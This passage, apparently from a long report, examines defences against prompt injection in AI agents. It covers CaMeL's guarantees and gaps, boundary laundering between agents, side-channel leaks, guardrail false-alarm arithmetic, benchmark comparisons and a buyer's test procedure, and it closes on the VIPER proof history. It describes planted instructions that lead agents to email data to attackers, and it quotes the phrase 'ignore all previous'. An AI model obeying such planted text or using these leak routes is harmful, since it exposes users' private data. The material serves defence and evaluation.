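The design may also help with privacy, because the planner's provider receives the request but not the emails. The quarantined model has an easier job, so a hospital could run a smaller model on its own computers and keep patients' messages there.

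### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL offers two guarantees, one stronger than the other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the stronger one control-flow integrity, which means that the agent performs only actions in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. An attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the agent takes. For example, if the plan is to accept a meeting when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry can make the agent decline. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

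The other guarantee is that no tool runs if its inputs break the policy. This is the guarantee that protects the address in Bob's reminder, and a flawed policy would weaken that protection.

The formal model covers a single agent whose tool calls all go through the interpreter. The attacker can control anything the tools return, but can't change the user's request, the policies or the interpreter. The result also assumes that the labels are accurate and that the tool descriptions, which the planner reads, can be trusted. A customer who connects a stranger's tool over MCP may be letting that stranger write text the planner reads.

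The current version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections inside its threat model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures and adds that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported 67% for the system, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) repeats that older figure.

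A loss of seven percentage points means CaMeL failed at about one in twelve of the tasks an undefended agent could do. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant that can send money, and perhaps too high for one that only files newsletters. Speed may be a bigger problem. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because a single task can involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times.

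### What CaMeL leaves out

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If the user is malicious, the planner may write a harmful program. An honest user can cause the same problem by pasting in text from a hostile web page, because the planner receives that text as part of the request. CaMeL still enforces its policies in both cases, so a rule against sending patient records outside the hospital would still apply.

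Somebody has to write those policies and keep them up to date. In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper says that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved" and names policies and users' weariness of approval prompts as problems. An agent could also finish half a job before a policy stops it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes checking plans in advance, describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter evaluates when a tool is about to run.

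In some tasks, the correct action depends on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding the meeting to the calendar. Whether the request is genuine cannot be determined from labels, so CaMeL has to rely on the user to decide.

CaMeL is not designed to stop false content that doesn't influence any action, so the false email about a supplier's bank account would still appear in the user's summary.

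The remaining gap is side channels, which leak information through a program's behaviour instead of its output. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number. No request contains the secret, but anyone who can count the requests learns it. An error can also leak information if it stops the program only when a secret has a particular value. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side-channel attacks on its own system, one of which uses errors that the attacker triggers.

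### From an argument to a theorem

In 2025, Tallam and Miller objected that CaMeL relied on benchmark results instead of formal verification. They wanted a mathematical model of the interpreter and a proof that a computer could check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) supplies some of the mathematics. It defines a small programming language for agents, uses it to write a CaMeL-style planner and proves a noninterference theorem.

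Noninterference is stricter than control-flow integrity. It roughly requires that if two runs differ only in their untrusted data, an observer who sees only the trusted results sees the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. The theorem makes an exception for programs that never finish. Branch steering would violate noninterference when it changes a result the observer can see, so a customer who reads "formally proved" needs to know which of the two properties was proved.

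The same work found that the CaMeL interpreter differs from its design. For example, a plan might set "urgent" to "no" and then change it to "yes" if an email mentions an invoice. If the email doesn't mention one, the second instruction never runs, and the interpreter may leave "urgent" labelled as trusted even though its value depends on the email. A proof about a correct interpreter doesn't apply to one with this flaw. Garby and colleagues also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a plan that a policy has blocked.

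### Proposals for companies

Tallam and Miller work at the company SentinelAI, and their paper mostly lists changes that would make CaMeL more practical for large organisations. They propose screening the user's request for suspicious links and phrases such as "ignore all previous", and checking the assistant's answers for hidden instructions before anyone reads them. Data from uploaded files would also carry its own label, which policies could use to keep that data out of irreversible actions.

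They sort actions into three tiers to reduce the number of approvals. Reading public or open internal data needs only a basic check of its source. Changing the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if the change involves untrusted data. Sending email or money needs the full check, plus approval with more than one form of identification. They would also write policies in a dedicated language so that a company with hundreds of tools could reuse and test them.

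Tallam and Miller also suggest reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary code for structured data. They report that these two changes cut cost and delay by up to half in their internal tests. To counter side channels, they suggest capping the number of iterations in loops that depend on secrets, treating errors as ordinary results and making operations take the same time whatever the data.

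The tiers and the policy language seem sensible, and ordinary code is a good replacement for an LLM wherever the data has a fixed format. I'm less convinced by the screening. Tallam and Miller cite studies in which filters for known phrases stopped fewer than 30% of new jailbreaks, so a filter for "ignore all previous" is a weak defense against hostile requests. It could still be useful against careless attacks, as long as nobody presents it as part of the guarantee.

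The changes also affect what the guarantee covers. If actions in the lowest tier skip the full check, the property no longer holds for them, and a reused plan is safe only if it fits the new request. Tallam and Miller don't test the combined system against attacks. A company that adopted all their ideas would have a more usable product but would need a new argument for its security.

### When agents give each other instructions

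Many companies now divide work between several agents, with one agent calling the others as tools. Peters-Gill, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL.

In one setup, an orchestrator worked with an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction. The notification agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added a step to send the email the attacker wanted.

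Each agent worked correctly on its own. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the notification agent's "user" was another agent passing on a stranger's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source will break control-flow integrity for some request if its agents can pass on tool results in requests to each other.

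The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can use by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on the output of a tool, and the data keeps its labels when it passes between agents.

They then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks against each combination of model and defence:

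| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

About nine attacks got past individual CaMeL, and all of them used boundary laundering. The averages depend almost entirely on two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence, probably because the attacks are old. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since adaptive attackers in large contests have found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

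On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner has to write the whole program in advance and can't add a step when a tool returns something unexpected. Stronger models write programs that handle more of these cases, so the losses may keep shrinking.

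The researchers ran all of these tests without security policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. The experiments therefore support the guarantee about plans but not the one about data, and nothing would have stopped an attacker who only wanted to change the address in Bob's reminder. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the interpreter's gap in tracking labels, and the proof covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single superior. Covering agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need further work.

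### AI Sequrity

Shumailov left Google DeepMind and founded the AI Sequrity Company to sell protection for agents. He was running it by October 2025, according to the notice for his Cambridge talk that month, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* Debenedetti joined him, so two of CaMeL's designers moved with the technology.

The link between research and product was unusually clear at Sequrity. Its *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents* cites the CaMeL paper, describes the planner, the quarantined model and the interpreter, and explains that the company started from this design. None of the four companies that switched to guardrails documented a comparable link for its latest product.

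Sequrity's *Secure Tool Use with Dual-LLM* gives an example in which a customer writes a policy that labels internal documents as confidential and forbids emailing them outside the company. A user then asks the assistant to send such a document to a Gmail address. The planner writes a program to fetch the document, put its text into an email and send it. The email inherits the text's confidential label, so the interpreter blocks the send. If the user gives a company address instead, the email goes out. The policy does more than protect against prompt injection, because it constrains the user as well as any attacker.

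According to a footnote to the same example, the product allows any tool that has no policy, unless the customer changes the default. A new customer can therefore run the full CaMeL design with hardly any control over data. This is convenient for a first trial, but it leaves out the data controls that CaMeL added to Willison's design.

The product also had a single-LLM mode for compatibility with customers' existing systems. Sequrity's *Available Features in Single-LLM Architecture* states that this mode can enforce only limited policies because it doesn't run a program or pass labels along. A customer who chose it would get neither of CaMeL's two guarantees.

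The company promised on its home page to "Stop Prompt Injections. For Good.", which contradicts the CaMeL paper's answer that the problem isn't fully solved. Its technical pages were more careful, offering "stronger guarantees" than a single LLM can. But one of them, *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents*, claims that a fooled quarantined model "can only return malformed data" and can't trigger an unauthorised action such as sending an email. The attacker's address in Bob's reminder is valid, so if the plan already includes an email and no policy checks the recipient, the email will go to the attacker.

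The most accurate short description is in the abstract for Shumailov's 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, which the blog cysecstream (2026) reposted. It calls security against attacks on the plan "provable" and security against attacks on the data "verifiable". A customer could reasonably take "verifiable" to mean that somebody still has to verify that security.

A June 2026 copy of Sequrity's home page has a notice that the company is winding down, although Shumailov still listed it as his affiliation in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that October. The notice doesn't include a reason. The design is public, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have released their version of the code, so another company could adopt it.

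### The case for limits built into the design

Shumailov's strongest argument for this type of product is that detectors stop working as attackers adapt. In his abstract, he mentions adaptive attacks like those that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. A detector has to recognise each new way of disguising an attack, but CaMeL's planner never reads the email that contains it, so a cleverer email doesn't help the attacker add a step to the plan.

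Narisetty and colleagues also point to SQL injection, which programmers ended by changing how they wrote queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones. They cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A correctly written rule against outside addresses gives the same result on every attempt.

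That doesn't yet prove that such designs survive a determined attacker in practice. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most of these designs mainly on fixed lists of attacks, as they once did with the detectors that later failed. To start filling this gap, Narisetty's team attacked Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules an LLM has drafted. The team disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping that the LLM would loosen the rules.

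On average, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the disguised attacks succeeded only 2.6% of the time against it. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many LLM calls. The researchers used a small open model and a single style of attack, and they suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, so they have a commercial interest in the result, although they state its limits plainly.

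The same test of CaMeL is left for future work. The next proposed attack would use only actions the policy already permits, such as sending an email to a colleague on the approved list.

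## Testing a product under the conditions it will meet

Most guardrails come with test scores instead of a proof. A score measures how one version of a tool did on one set of examples, and attacks often make up a large share of those examples. A hospital that installs the tool will give it different text, nearly all of it harmless, and will choose its own settings. The vendor will update the tool, and attackers will look for whatever it misses. Any of these differences can make the score a poor guide to how well the tool will work at the hospital.

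### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a guardrail checks a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 98% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests.

- It catches 98 of the 100 attacks and misses two.
- The other 999,900 requests are harmless, and 1% of them is 9,999 false alarms.
- Staff therefore get 98 + 9,999 = 10,097 alerts, of which 98, or 0.97%, are real.

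Fewer than one alert in 100 is an attack, even though both error rates look low. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take 337 hours a day, the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If the tool blocks whatever it flags, it stops about 10,000 legitimate requests a day.

Better detection hardly helps. A tool that caught all 100 attacks would still produce 10,099 alerts. A lower false positive rate helps much more:

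| False positive rate | False alarms a day | All alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,097 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,098 | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 198 | 49.5% |

When the false positive rate is 0.01%, about half the alerts are real, because attacks also make up 0.01% of requests. One person can check the alerts in a day.

Buyers rarely know how many attacks they face, but the number of attacks barely affects the number of false alarms. A buyer can therefore ask the vendor how many false alarms to expect per million harmless requests, and what share of attacks the tool catches at the same setting. A detection rate is useless without the false positive rate, because a tool that flagged everything would detect 100% of attacks.

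The F1 score, which many comparisons use, hides the problem. On a test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, the guardrail in the example would score 0.985 out of 1. On the million requests, with the same error rates but a much smaller proportion of attacks, it would score 0.02.

A buyer should also ask how many harmless examples the vendor used. If a tool raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless examples, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a tool called prompt-shield, reports that a rival detector achieved a false positive rate of 0.5% on a test set of 465 records. Since 0.5% of 465 is about two, that figure depends on one or two mistakes. The rival's training and test data also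 came from the same collection, which makes a low rate easier to achieve.

### The same detector on different inputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests whether a detector's benchmark score predicts its performance inside an agent. There, the detector mostly reads tool outputs, such as calendar entries and database records, which look quite different from the prompts in many test sets.

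Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without an LLM and recorded the outputs. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, reran the calls, and labelled any output that changed as an attack. The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

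To compare 15 detectors fairly, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless items in a test, then counted the attacks it caught. The first two columns of figures below use the detectors' default thresholds instead.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught in AgentDojo | In τ-bench | In BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
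| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first among the detectors on BIPIA and nearly last on AgentDojo. Across the whole group, a detector's rank on one benchmark was essentially unrelated to its rank on the other. Mozilla.ai's November 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, had used BIPIA's email and table tasks and, according to Liu's summary, concluded that PIGuard detects this kind of attack effectively. A team that chose PIGuard for an agent on that basis could have found that it performed much worse than expected.

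PIGuard's training data, which includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, explains much of the difference. Liu tested only with BIPIA attacks that weren't in that data, but they came from the same source and sat in the same kinds of document. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so training on the wording didn't help once the surrounding text had changed. Horizon-Labs had trained on instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks.

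False positives were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, but their false-positive rates on ordinary prose predicted neither well. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that read only "Password updated."

The columns for flagged outputs and stopped tasks differ because one false alarm can stop a whole task. With a false positive rate of 1% per output, a task with 18 tool calls would have about a one-in-six chance of being stopped, if the errors were independent.

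### Settings, updates and attackers

A customer can change a detector's behaviour without changing the model. Sheltron, another of Liu's detectors, accepts a label for a text's source. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when Liu labelled them "other", but only 4.4% when Liu labelled them "tool result". *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested nine products in their default configuration, which treats the vendors equally but may not resemble any customer's setup.

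Format also affects larger models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) showed models the same web pages in several formats, and the share of attacks they caught was 14 to 16 percentage points lower when the page was in Markdown, a simple text format, though the full attack was still there. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate among the leading models, at 3.77–4.84%. At that rate, it would raise at least 37,700 false alarms on a million harmless pages like those in the test.

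The same benchmark compared detecting an attack with resisting it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, it had flagged that instruction as an attack in a separate test. A good detector doesn't guarantee that the assistant will behave well, so a buyer has to test the assistant and its guardrail together.

Updates can make a tool better in one way and worse in another. In a comparison described below, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 when used as a jailbreak detector (12.5% against 15.9%), but it also caught fewer attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). Developers can also stop maintaining a product while its scores stay online. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three open tools and found that LLM Guard caught every attack but raised the most false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested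 LLM Guard on harmless prompts that look like attacks. With its threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught no attacks. The tool's developers archived it in July 2026 and no longer maintain it, according to the Agent Security Index, a directory of 102 tools.

All of these tests used fixed attacks, but researchers who designed attacks for a specific defence have broken most of the published defences they tried. Liu therefore treats the study's detection rates as upper bounds. The false positive rates don't have this weakness, because nobody is trying to make harmless text look suspicious.

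### Comparisons of products on sale

Liu left out closed commercial services. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) included one, Lakera Guard, among the 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* compares commercial products from AWS, Microsoft, Lakera and DKnownAI, and ranks DKnownAI's own product first.

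| Comparison and product | Test material | Attacks detected | Harmless items flagged | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks: Lakera Guard | 15,475 prompts and two public datasets | 95.3% | 81.9% | Researchers with a government grant |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection: Lakera Guard | Two public datasets | 95.6% | 14.4% | The same |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection: PIGuard | Two public datasets | 92.1% | 0.3% | The same |
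| *A Comparative Evaluation*: DKnownAI Guard | 1,018 examples from eight public datasets | 96.5% | 9.6% | DKnownAI |

Many of the harmless items in the test behind the 81.9% figure are innocent questions written in the style of a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues label them harmless based on what the user is asking for, but a vendor whose product is meant to stop any attempted jailbreak could count alerts on them as correct. In one of the datasets, every harmless item is also a rewording of the same sentence. The figure is a good reason to ask Lakera what its product treats as an attack, but it shouldn't be used in calculations about ordinary traffic.

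PIGuard's 0.3% should not be used in such a calculation either, because PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in Liu's study. The two public datasets were released before PIGuard, so its developers could have trained it on them. If DKnownAI's test resembled a customer's traffic, its 9.6% would mean about 96,000 false alarms a day on a million harmless requests.

Even careful independent testers can favour a product by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97% on harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the small model recognised the other model's style. After they used an unrelated model to rephrase those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

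BELLS-O also measured delay and cost. On content moderation (spotting openly harmful requests and answers), the best specialised tools matched the best general-purpose LLMs and typically ran about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models usually caught more attacks with fewer false alarms, but they were slower, and the closed ones cost much more. BELLS-O's predecessor, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), found general-purpose models consistently better than specialised products and judged none of the five commercial systems it tested good enough for high-stakes use. Both the systems and the test data changed between the two editions, so it's hard to say how much the specialised tools have improved.

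Vendors run several of the other comparisons. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI's index of 24 systems puts the company's own products at the top of most categories. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the guardrails built into three cloud platforms and found that they often flagged harmless requests to review code. The finding is a useful warning for software companies, although Palo Alto Networks sells competing products. A vendor can also do well in a test it doesn't control. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission built from 40 datasets. GuardBench doesn't measure delay or cost.

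Commercial testing laboratories entered the field in 2026. In April, SecureIQLab began testing AI firewalls in 32 scenarios, without a commission from any vendor. Its public test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), is written to comply with the antivirus industry's standard for product tests. NSS Labs had announced its own programme in March, with the test equipment maker Keysight as lead partner (NSS Labs, 2026). That programme matches each test to the features described in a product's public documentation, so buyers will need to check whether two products went through the same tests. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported the laboratory's white paper on the subject. Buyers should ask who pays for each test and whether a vendor can block publication of a bad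 result, although the companies' support doesn't show that the results will be biased.

All 17 guardrails listed in the Agent Security Index on 20 November 2026 were still marked "Lab: pending". The directory checks its entries against vendors' own sites. This can confirm that a vendor advertises a feature, but not that the feature works.

### What secrecy protects

A vendor may refuse to explain how its detector works, arguing that attackers would use the information. This argument has some merit. An attacker with a copy of the detector can practise on it at no risk, as often as they like, and a published list of training examples would show which attacks the vendor had overlooked.

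But many attackers can still practise by buying the product or using a service that runs it. Secrecy only slows them down, and it also makes honest checking harder. Liu could explain PIGuard's high BIPIA score only because its developers had published the training data. Only one other detector's developers had published theirs in enough detail. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* makes a related complaint that proprietary guardrails were long "visible only through unexplained refusals", whereas anyone can evaluate an open one.

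Secrecy is also justified for much less information than vendors may want to withhold. An attacker would learn almost nothing about the detection method from a false positive rate, the number of harmless examples behind it, the version tested and the date. Vendors could show anything more sensitive to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, as with Gray Swan's attack data. Protecting the method is also a poor reason to stop customers from measuring false alarms on their own email.

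### Many mechanisms, few for strong attackers

A guardrail is only one way to control an AI system in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring such systems, verifying what they do and enforcing limits on them. They include identifying the customer behind each request, signing records of tool calls so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, filtering outputs and shutting down a deployment. Ansari concludes that 15 of the 20 are commercially available, meaning that a major provider already runs the underlying technology.

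Ansari reached this judgement by reading documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of AWS, and rating each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The unweighted kappa was 0.53, and seven mechanisms are too few to establish how reliable the ratings are.

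Ansari then rated each mechanism against attackers with different roles and resources. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against a malicious user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service. None was adequate against a state that runs the AI system, because the state can switch most of them off. Output filtering, the mechanism closest to the guardrails in this market, was adequate only against users and operators with few resources.

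These ratings are one researcher's interpretation of documents, and the second rater checked only availability, not strength against attackers. Where providers differed, Ansari usually rated the strongest version available, so a particular customer's protection may be weaker. A hospital running its own assistant can ignore the hostile state operator, but the fall from 13 to three applies to it directly. "Commercially available" means that a hospital can buy a tool, but the hospital still has to decide which attackers it expects.

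### What critical infrastructure needs from a test

Electricity grids, water systems and hospitals have less room for error than most businesses. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI changes the security risks these services face. The team, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, screened 250 sources and kept 226. They examined these using 50 questions, grouped the answers into 21 categories, and compared what researchers assume with the conditions operators describe.

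They found five gaps between research and practice:

- **Tempo:** researchers measure AI-assisted attacks in controlled settings, while real defenders have to wait for people to confirm and approve a response.
- **Visibility:** researchers can often inspect the model and its data, but operators may depend on a vendor's closed system.
- **Scope:** a test usually covers one system, whereas a real failure can spread to others.
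- **Oversight:** a paper may assume that a human is in charge, without asking whether an operator under pressure could understand and override the AI.
- **Capacity:** prototypes assume skilled staff and established procedures that many organisations don't have.

Thapa and colleagues also describe four reasons promising research doesn't reach operators. General principles don't become step-by-step procedures, and prototypes don't fit old equipment. Experiments leave out constraints such as short maintenance windows. Overlapping rules make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

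Thapa and colleagues call their work a qualitative synthesis and don't claim to show how common each problem is. The evidence is also uneven, with 157 sources on new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 on failures that spread between systems.

Their most practical proposal is to measure the time from the start of an incident until someone contains it. Their other four criteria for judging a defence are usable explanations, robustness to attack, control over suppliers' components and a plan for responding to incidents. In the base-rate example, the guardrail may flag an attack within a fifth of a second, which is the time a laboratory test would record. But if that alert then waits behind thousands of false ones, the attacker could have hours to work.

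### A test procedure for a buyer

Zeltser (2026), in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, warns that vendors name products after what they hope the products will do, and that the same demonstration can support several sales pitches. Before seeing a demonstration, a buyer should write down which actions the product has to prevent, such as sending patient records outside the hospital. The following tests can then show whether the product prevents them.

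1. **Fix the version.** Record the versions of the guardrail and the main model, the threshold, the rules, and the format in which text reaches the detector. If the vendor can't hold its service still during the test, record the dates and ask it to report any changes. Then get permission for all the tests below in writing before signing, since some contracts restrict them.

2. **Use the organisation's own harmless traffic.** Set the guardrail to record only for a few weeks, and have staff check a random sample of its alerts. The traffic should include awkward but legitimate material, such as IT notices full of instructions and the security team's own discussions of attacks. Choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure false positives on another. Liu did both on the same data, which slightly flatters the detectors. A hospital may need to run this test on its own computers to protect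 patients' privacy.

3. **Measure utility and delay.** Give the assistant the same set of everyday tasks with the guardrail on and off, and compare how many it completes. Record the slowest 1% of responses as well as the typical one, and repeat the test at the busiest time of day. Switch the guardrail off without warning to see whether the system fails open or closed. Finally, plant a harmless test alert and time how long staff take to contain the supposed incident.

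4. **Commission adaptive testing.** Hire people who don't work for the vendor, tell them how the defence works, and let them attack a copy of the whole system that contains only invented data. They should report how many attempts they made and how often they achieved a forbidden action, since a bypassed detector matters less if another control stopped the email. Agree on the budget beforehand, because "no successful attacks" after one afternoon is weak evidence. Any attacks they find should stay confidential until the vendor has had time to respond.

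5. **Repeat after every update.** An update includes a new main model, a new tool for the agent or a changed rule, as well as a new version of the guardrail. A fixed set of harmless messages and known attacks can run automatically each time. Keep part of that set from the vendor, or it may end up in the training data and produce the kind of score that PIGuard got on BIPIA. Adaptive testing costs too much to repeat in full for every small change, but a major change should trigger a new round.

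A small clinic couldn't afford all of this, but it could count false alarms for a month, test the few actions that would do the most harm, and share the cost of adaptive testing with other clinics that use the same product. Each clinic would have to repeat the test on harmless traffic, because their messages and settings differ.

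## How proofs have been overstated in selling products

A clinic can count false alarms for a month, but few customers have the skills to check a mathematical proof, so they rely on the vendor's description of it. AI Sequrity's promise to stop prompt injections "for good" shows how far a slogan can exceed a guarantee. The best-documented dispute over such a claim, from the 1980s, concerned a microprocessor called VIPER.

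### A chip for aircraft and reactors

Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER for systems in which a computer error could kill people. In *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987), the project's leader, Kershaw, argued that computers could prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but weren't yet reliable enough to trust with human lives.

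The designers kept the chip simple, partly to make it easier to reason about mathematically. It has few registers (the small stores that hold the numbers in use), and it stops when it detects an error such as an illegal instruction.

Avra Cohn did most of the machine-checked proof work on VIPER at Cambridge University, under contract to RSRE. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn quotes a December 1987 brochure from Charter Technologies, an English company that had licensed VIPER technology. According to the brochure, VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market to come with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". The same claim appeared on the registration form for a 1988 symposium at RSRE.

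Overstated claims about proofs can start with a product's designers rather than its salespeople. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes a 1987 journal article in which two of the chip's designers wrote that formal methods had proved the gate-level designs correct.

### Four descriptions of one processor

RSRE described VIPER at four levels of detail. A full proof would have had to connect the top level to the bottom one.

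| Level | What it describes | Evidence that it agrees with a level above |
|---|---|---|
| Top | What each instruction does to the memory and registers | None needed, as this is the specification |
| Major state | The steps within an instruction, such as fetching it or reading memory | Cohn's machine-checked proof against the top level |
| Block | The chip's main parts, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit | Cohn's unfinished proof against the top level |
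| Gate | The logic gates that the manufacturers would build | Simulations against the block level, with no proof that they covered every case |

Cohn began with the top two levels. An instruction can follow any of 24 sequences of steps. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) works out the combined effect of the steps in each sequence and proves that it matches the top-level specification. The proof took six months and more than a million elementary inferences.

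One of the designers had already proved this link by hand. Cohn found errors in the major-state description that invalidated the earlier proof. One error was that the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips didn't have these errors, because the manufacturers had worked from other documents.

The finished proof covers less of the processor than its length suggests. Both descriptions use the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn never had to work out what the unit does, and the proof would hold even if the unit got every sum wrong.

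The block level does include arithmetic, but RSRE had supplied part of it as drawings. Cohn had to turn these into formulas, with some guesswork, and at first swapped the names of two lines. The faulty version gave plausible results, and Cohn noticed the mistake only later, during an unsystematic inspection.

Cohn then derived what each instruction does at the block level but didn't finish comparing the results with the top level. For example, the top-level specification for addition computes a 34-bit sum and keeps the last 32 bits, while the block model computes a 33-bit sum and keeps the last 32. A person can see that these should agree, much as 0132 and 132 both end in 32, but the theorem prover needed a library of facts about strings of bits, which nobody had written. Other cases were much less obvious, and money was short. Cohn gave the results to the designers, who read them and found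 no obvious errors.

RSRE checked the gate level with a method called intelligent exhaustion. Engineers simulated the gates and the block description side by side and compared their outputs. They saved time by leaving irrelevant inputs unspecified. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, so one test covers both values of the other input.

The engineers ran more than 6,000 such tests, but nobody proved that the tests covered every case. Addition was again the hardest part. Checking the carry output of an adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² tests for *n*-bit numbers, which is 64 for four bits and about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the connections between them.

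### What the reviewers objected to

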